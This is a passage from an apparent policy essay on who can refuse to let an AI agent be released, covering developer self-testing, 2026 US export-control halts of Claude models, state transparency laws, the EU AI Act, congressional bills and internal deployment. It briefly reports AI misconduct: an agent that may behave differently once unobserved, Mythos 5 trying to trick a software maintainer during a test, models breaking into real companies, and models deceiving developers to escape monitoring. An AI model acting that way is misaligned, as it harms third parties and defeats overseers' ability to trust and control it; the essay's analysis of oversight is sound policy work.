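The conflict is most harmful at the earliest gates. When a developer is deciding whether to continue training a model or give it to staff, there is little or no real use to examine, so the developer must rely on contained tests. By general release, it can add records of its own staff's work with the model. The early gates also matter more than they used to. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself.

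An agent's ability to recognise a test matters least at the gates that widen its permissions, because an organisation can combine real tasks with tight limits. In the accounts office, the agent works on genuine invoices while the bank and the clerk prevent it from sending money unchecked. The agent may still notice the clerk and behave differently once nobody approves its payments. The office can reduce this risk by choosing payments at random for later review and giving the agent no sign of which ones.

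## Who could refuse to let an agent pass?

No American law requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing an AI agent. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, judges the results and earns revenue from the agent if it passes. Outside testers can report what they find but cannot stop a release. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless forced two models off the market and delayed a third, without publishing the standard the models had to meet.

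### Why a defence gate binds

A government has nearly all the power over a new weapon. It decides what it needs, pays for the design, tests the result and supplies the troops who will use it. If it refuses to order full production, funding stops, and the contractor usually needs the same government's permission to sell the weapon abroad. Congress can also require a test by law, as it did with the Director's report, and cut the budget of a programme that skips it.

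Even with these powers, an official may buy a weapon that failed its test. But a refusal is easy to enforce, because the government only has to stop paying.

Over a commercial agent, the same powers belong to different people.

| Power | Weapon | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Government testers | The developer |
| Running them | An independent agency, for the operational test | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders |
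| Paying for development | The government | Investors and customers |
| Refusing to buy | The government, which can end the programme | Each customer, for itself |
| Withdrawing it from use | The armed forces | The developer for everyone; a customer for its own staff |

An accounts office that rejects an agent protects its own payments, but the developer can still sell the agent to another office. People outside the sale cannot refuse it. For example, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick during a British test was neither a customer nor a participant.

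A developer that judges its own test results can be lenient without cheating, because it can choose among several reasonable tests and decide which differences matter. It also knows roughly what a month's delay would cost, while the harm a delay might prevent is uncertain. For example, an examiner with no interest in usability might have asked for another alignment test before Anthropic chose the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5.

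### What outside testers can do

The US government's main public testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). These tests measure what a model could do if misused, so they would not show whether an agent pays an accounts office's invoices reliably.

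Testers may have little time. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary framework that gives agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. A month may be enough to find out whether a model can break into computers, but the accounts office's longest trial would take 50 weeks.

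The public may not learn what the American testers find. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal story that administration officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, a request that raised concerns about their independence. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more protection, because the Secretary of Defense cannot edit the Director's reports.

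The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it has continued to publish. It has no veto, so OpenAI could weigh the institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra against its own safeguards and still release the model.

Private evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR are in a weaker position because a developer can stop inviting them. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

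Private auditors may soon have a larger role. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and standards for controlling models and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. How much the auditors can achieve will depend on contract terms such as which systems they may inspect, whether they may publish and who can dismiss them.

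### How the US government stopped releases anyway

By its own terms, the June order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to immediately cut off foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

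The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar view, though the think tank generally favours faster technological progress.

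The administration rejects this description. In July, CNBC reported that officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to an article in Just Security, mandatory approval would need either an existing law, which the June order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. Export controls rest on existing law, but that law governs who may receive a technology, not whether an agent is safe for an American office to use.

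These decisions show that the government can stop a release, but they do not amount to a well-defined gate. The National Security Agency's director uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Officials finished the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had read it. It is also unclear who makes the final decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House competing for influence over the response to Mythos.

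Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when they face review. US weapons programmes similarly keep many test results secret but publish the rules on who must approve what.

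### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require developers to publish or report information. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted their emphasis from liability to transparency. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

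California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets a score that a model must reach. A developer that had described its methods honestly and followed them could lawfully release a dangerous agent.

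The definitions also leave out many of the failures an office would worry about. Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. California requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that sent 100 wrong payments a day across thousands of offices would not qualify. The state laws do count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left those cases out.

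The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained its main powers to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is close to a veto, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

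### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three plans that would give the US government clear power to refuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it mainly requires | Who tests | How a release could be stopped |
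|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports and independent tests, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The government can withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal or external deployment, against government standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

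The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the regulator doesn't act. If the government can only block a release, the developer can go ahead when a busy regulator misses a problem, whereas a developer that needs approval has to wait. The MONITOR Act therefore comes closest to the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. That version required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden some new state laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's revision.

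Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover cases like the summer's accidental break-ins. It also has one Republican supporter, while the other two have none. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

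None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

### What would a civilian legal review check?

A legal weapons review works partly because one body of law, international humanitarian law, contains most of the relevant rules. An office agent may come under a different law for each thing it does. Goussac and Liivoja's functional approach to military AI, which checks the law on each of a system's functions, could also work for an agent in an accounts office.

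| What the agent does | Relevant law | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers | Fraud and sanctions | Whether it can pay a false or forbidden account |
| Reads supplier and salary records | Privacy | Which records it can reach and where it can send them |
| Emails customers about unpaid bills | Consumer protection and debt collection | Whether it threatens or misleads them |
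| Looks things up online | Computer misuse | Whether it stops when a website refuses access |

The reviewer could then approve the agent with conditions, as a weapons reviewer does. For example, the reviewer might let the agent send reminders but leave any threat of legal action to a person.

The work could be split into two reviews. The developer, or a regulator, would look for behaviour that is illegal almost everywhere, such as breaking into computers. The organisation using the agent would check it against the rules for its own trade and country. In banking and medicine, existing regulators could examine this second review. Utah has already done something similar by writing the limits of its prescribing pilots into contracts.

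Civilian law would make the job harder than a weapons review in two ways. Criminals may be among the customers for a general-purpose agent, so its reviewer must consider misuse, which a weapons reviewer can mostly ignore. Many criminal laws also depend on intent. Under the June executive order, the Attorney General is to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data, but in the summer's incidents nobody had told the models to attack real companies, so prosecutors might find no one who had meant to commit the crime.

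Civil liability could fill that gap, since a court can order compensation without proof that anyone intended harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed framework for AI regulation, says that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences. But it notes that the proposal states liability only as a principle, which lawmakers would still have to turn into a workable standard.

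A favourable legal review would not show that an agent was safe or useful. It would only remove one reason to refuse it.

### Should approval be binding?

AI developers have at least as much reason to want good test results as the managers of weapons programmes do. Requiring a regulator's approval would give the decision to someone who does not profit from granting it. It would also weaken the argument that a careful company only falls behind by pausing, because every competitor under the same regulator would face the same rule.

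Opponents worry about delay. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, credits American leadership in AI to innovation and praises the June order for rejecting licensing. Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a useful model from network defenders, though a limited release like that of Mythos Preview can ease that problem. The burden of a short review is probably modest for a model that will be on sale for months, but it would be much greater if every update, tool and new permission had to go through the same process.

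Scarce expertise may be the more serious practical obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a gate constrains developers only as far as the testing centre has the capacity to test their systems. Suppose five developers each release a new model every two months and each review takes 30 days. The regulator would receive 30 models a year and have about two and a half reviews under way at any one time, which a well-paid team could manage. If it also had to review ten major updates for every new model, the number under way would rise to about 27.

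Private verifiers could share that work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. Such a market could adapt faster than a government department. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, they may choose lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this market would have to be built from scratch, while government testing might be faster and more independent, since it would cover only about five leading developers. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers and charging developers a fee.

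Capture by industry or politicians is also a danger. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Large companies can also benefit from strict rules that smaller ones struggle to meet. OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework.

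Politicians could use approval to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic before it restricted the company's models. Those restrictions may have been justified, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria. The Center proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a decision. A licensing law would probably end up in court anyway, because some of what a model produces may count as protected speech.

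Rival countries limit what any national gate can do. An American regulator cannot delay a Chinese developer, and if it delayed American ones for long, customers might switch to Chinese models the regulator had never tested. This is a good reason to keep reviews short and to seek common standards with other governments. It is a weaker argument against having reviews at all, because foreign companies that sell to American hospitals and banks already have to meet American rules, and the same could apply to AI.

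On balance, binding approval looks justified for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, if the regulator publishes its criteria, works to a deadline and has enough staff, and if developers can appeal. The case is much weaker for ordinary office agents, whose customers can test them locally and limit their permissions. The June order already provides one piece of a narrow system, a government benchmark that measures when a model has become dangerous. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that a compulsory system would need this benchmark.

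### Models that anyone can download

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator that later discovers a danger can do little to block the model. It can order American companies to stop hosting it, but it cannot delete the copies on private computers. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so testers should evaluate such a model with its safeguards removed.

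Releasing a model in stages could supply some of the missing evidence. A developer might offer the model through its own servers for six months, watch for misuse and publish the weights only if nothing serious emerged. The developer could still withdraw the model during the trial, though the trial would not reveal everything a retrained copy could do.

The usual legal thresholds do not fit downloadable models well. According to FPF, the Great American AI Act draft would have covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. That protects small firms from heavy paperwork, but a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it even if the model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act handles this better by excusing open-source developers from some duties unless their models pose the most serious risks.

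Foreign models are even harder to block. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists an assessment of the model by the American testing centre. Such an assessment can warn users and help agencies decide what to buy, but it cannot prevent the release.

### Use inside the company

A gate placed before public release cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier, while its developer is training, testing or using it. The voluntary framework in the June order applies to the 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a company could use the model internally for months before that period began.

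According to DW, the export controls barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. American staff could have kept using the same models with the same permissions, so the rule did little to prevent an accident.

California's law covers internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models, but the state has no power to approve or refuse that use.

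Of the three federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before internal deployment. It would also let the testing centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

Lawmakers would have to define when internal deployment begins. A workable starting point would be when a developer first lets a model act on systems the developer relies on, such as its code, its security controls or the training of its next model. Staff could then experiment freely in a sandbox, and evaluators would have to approve the model before it left. An earlier starting point, such as an engineer typing a question into an unfinished model, would require evaluators to approve almost every experiment.
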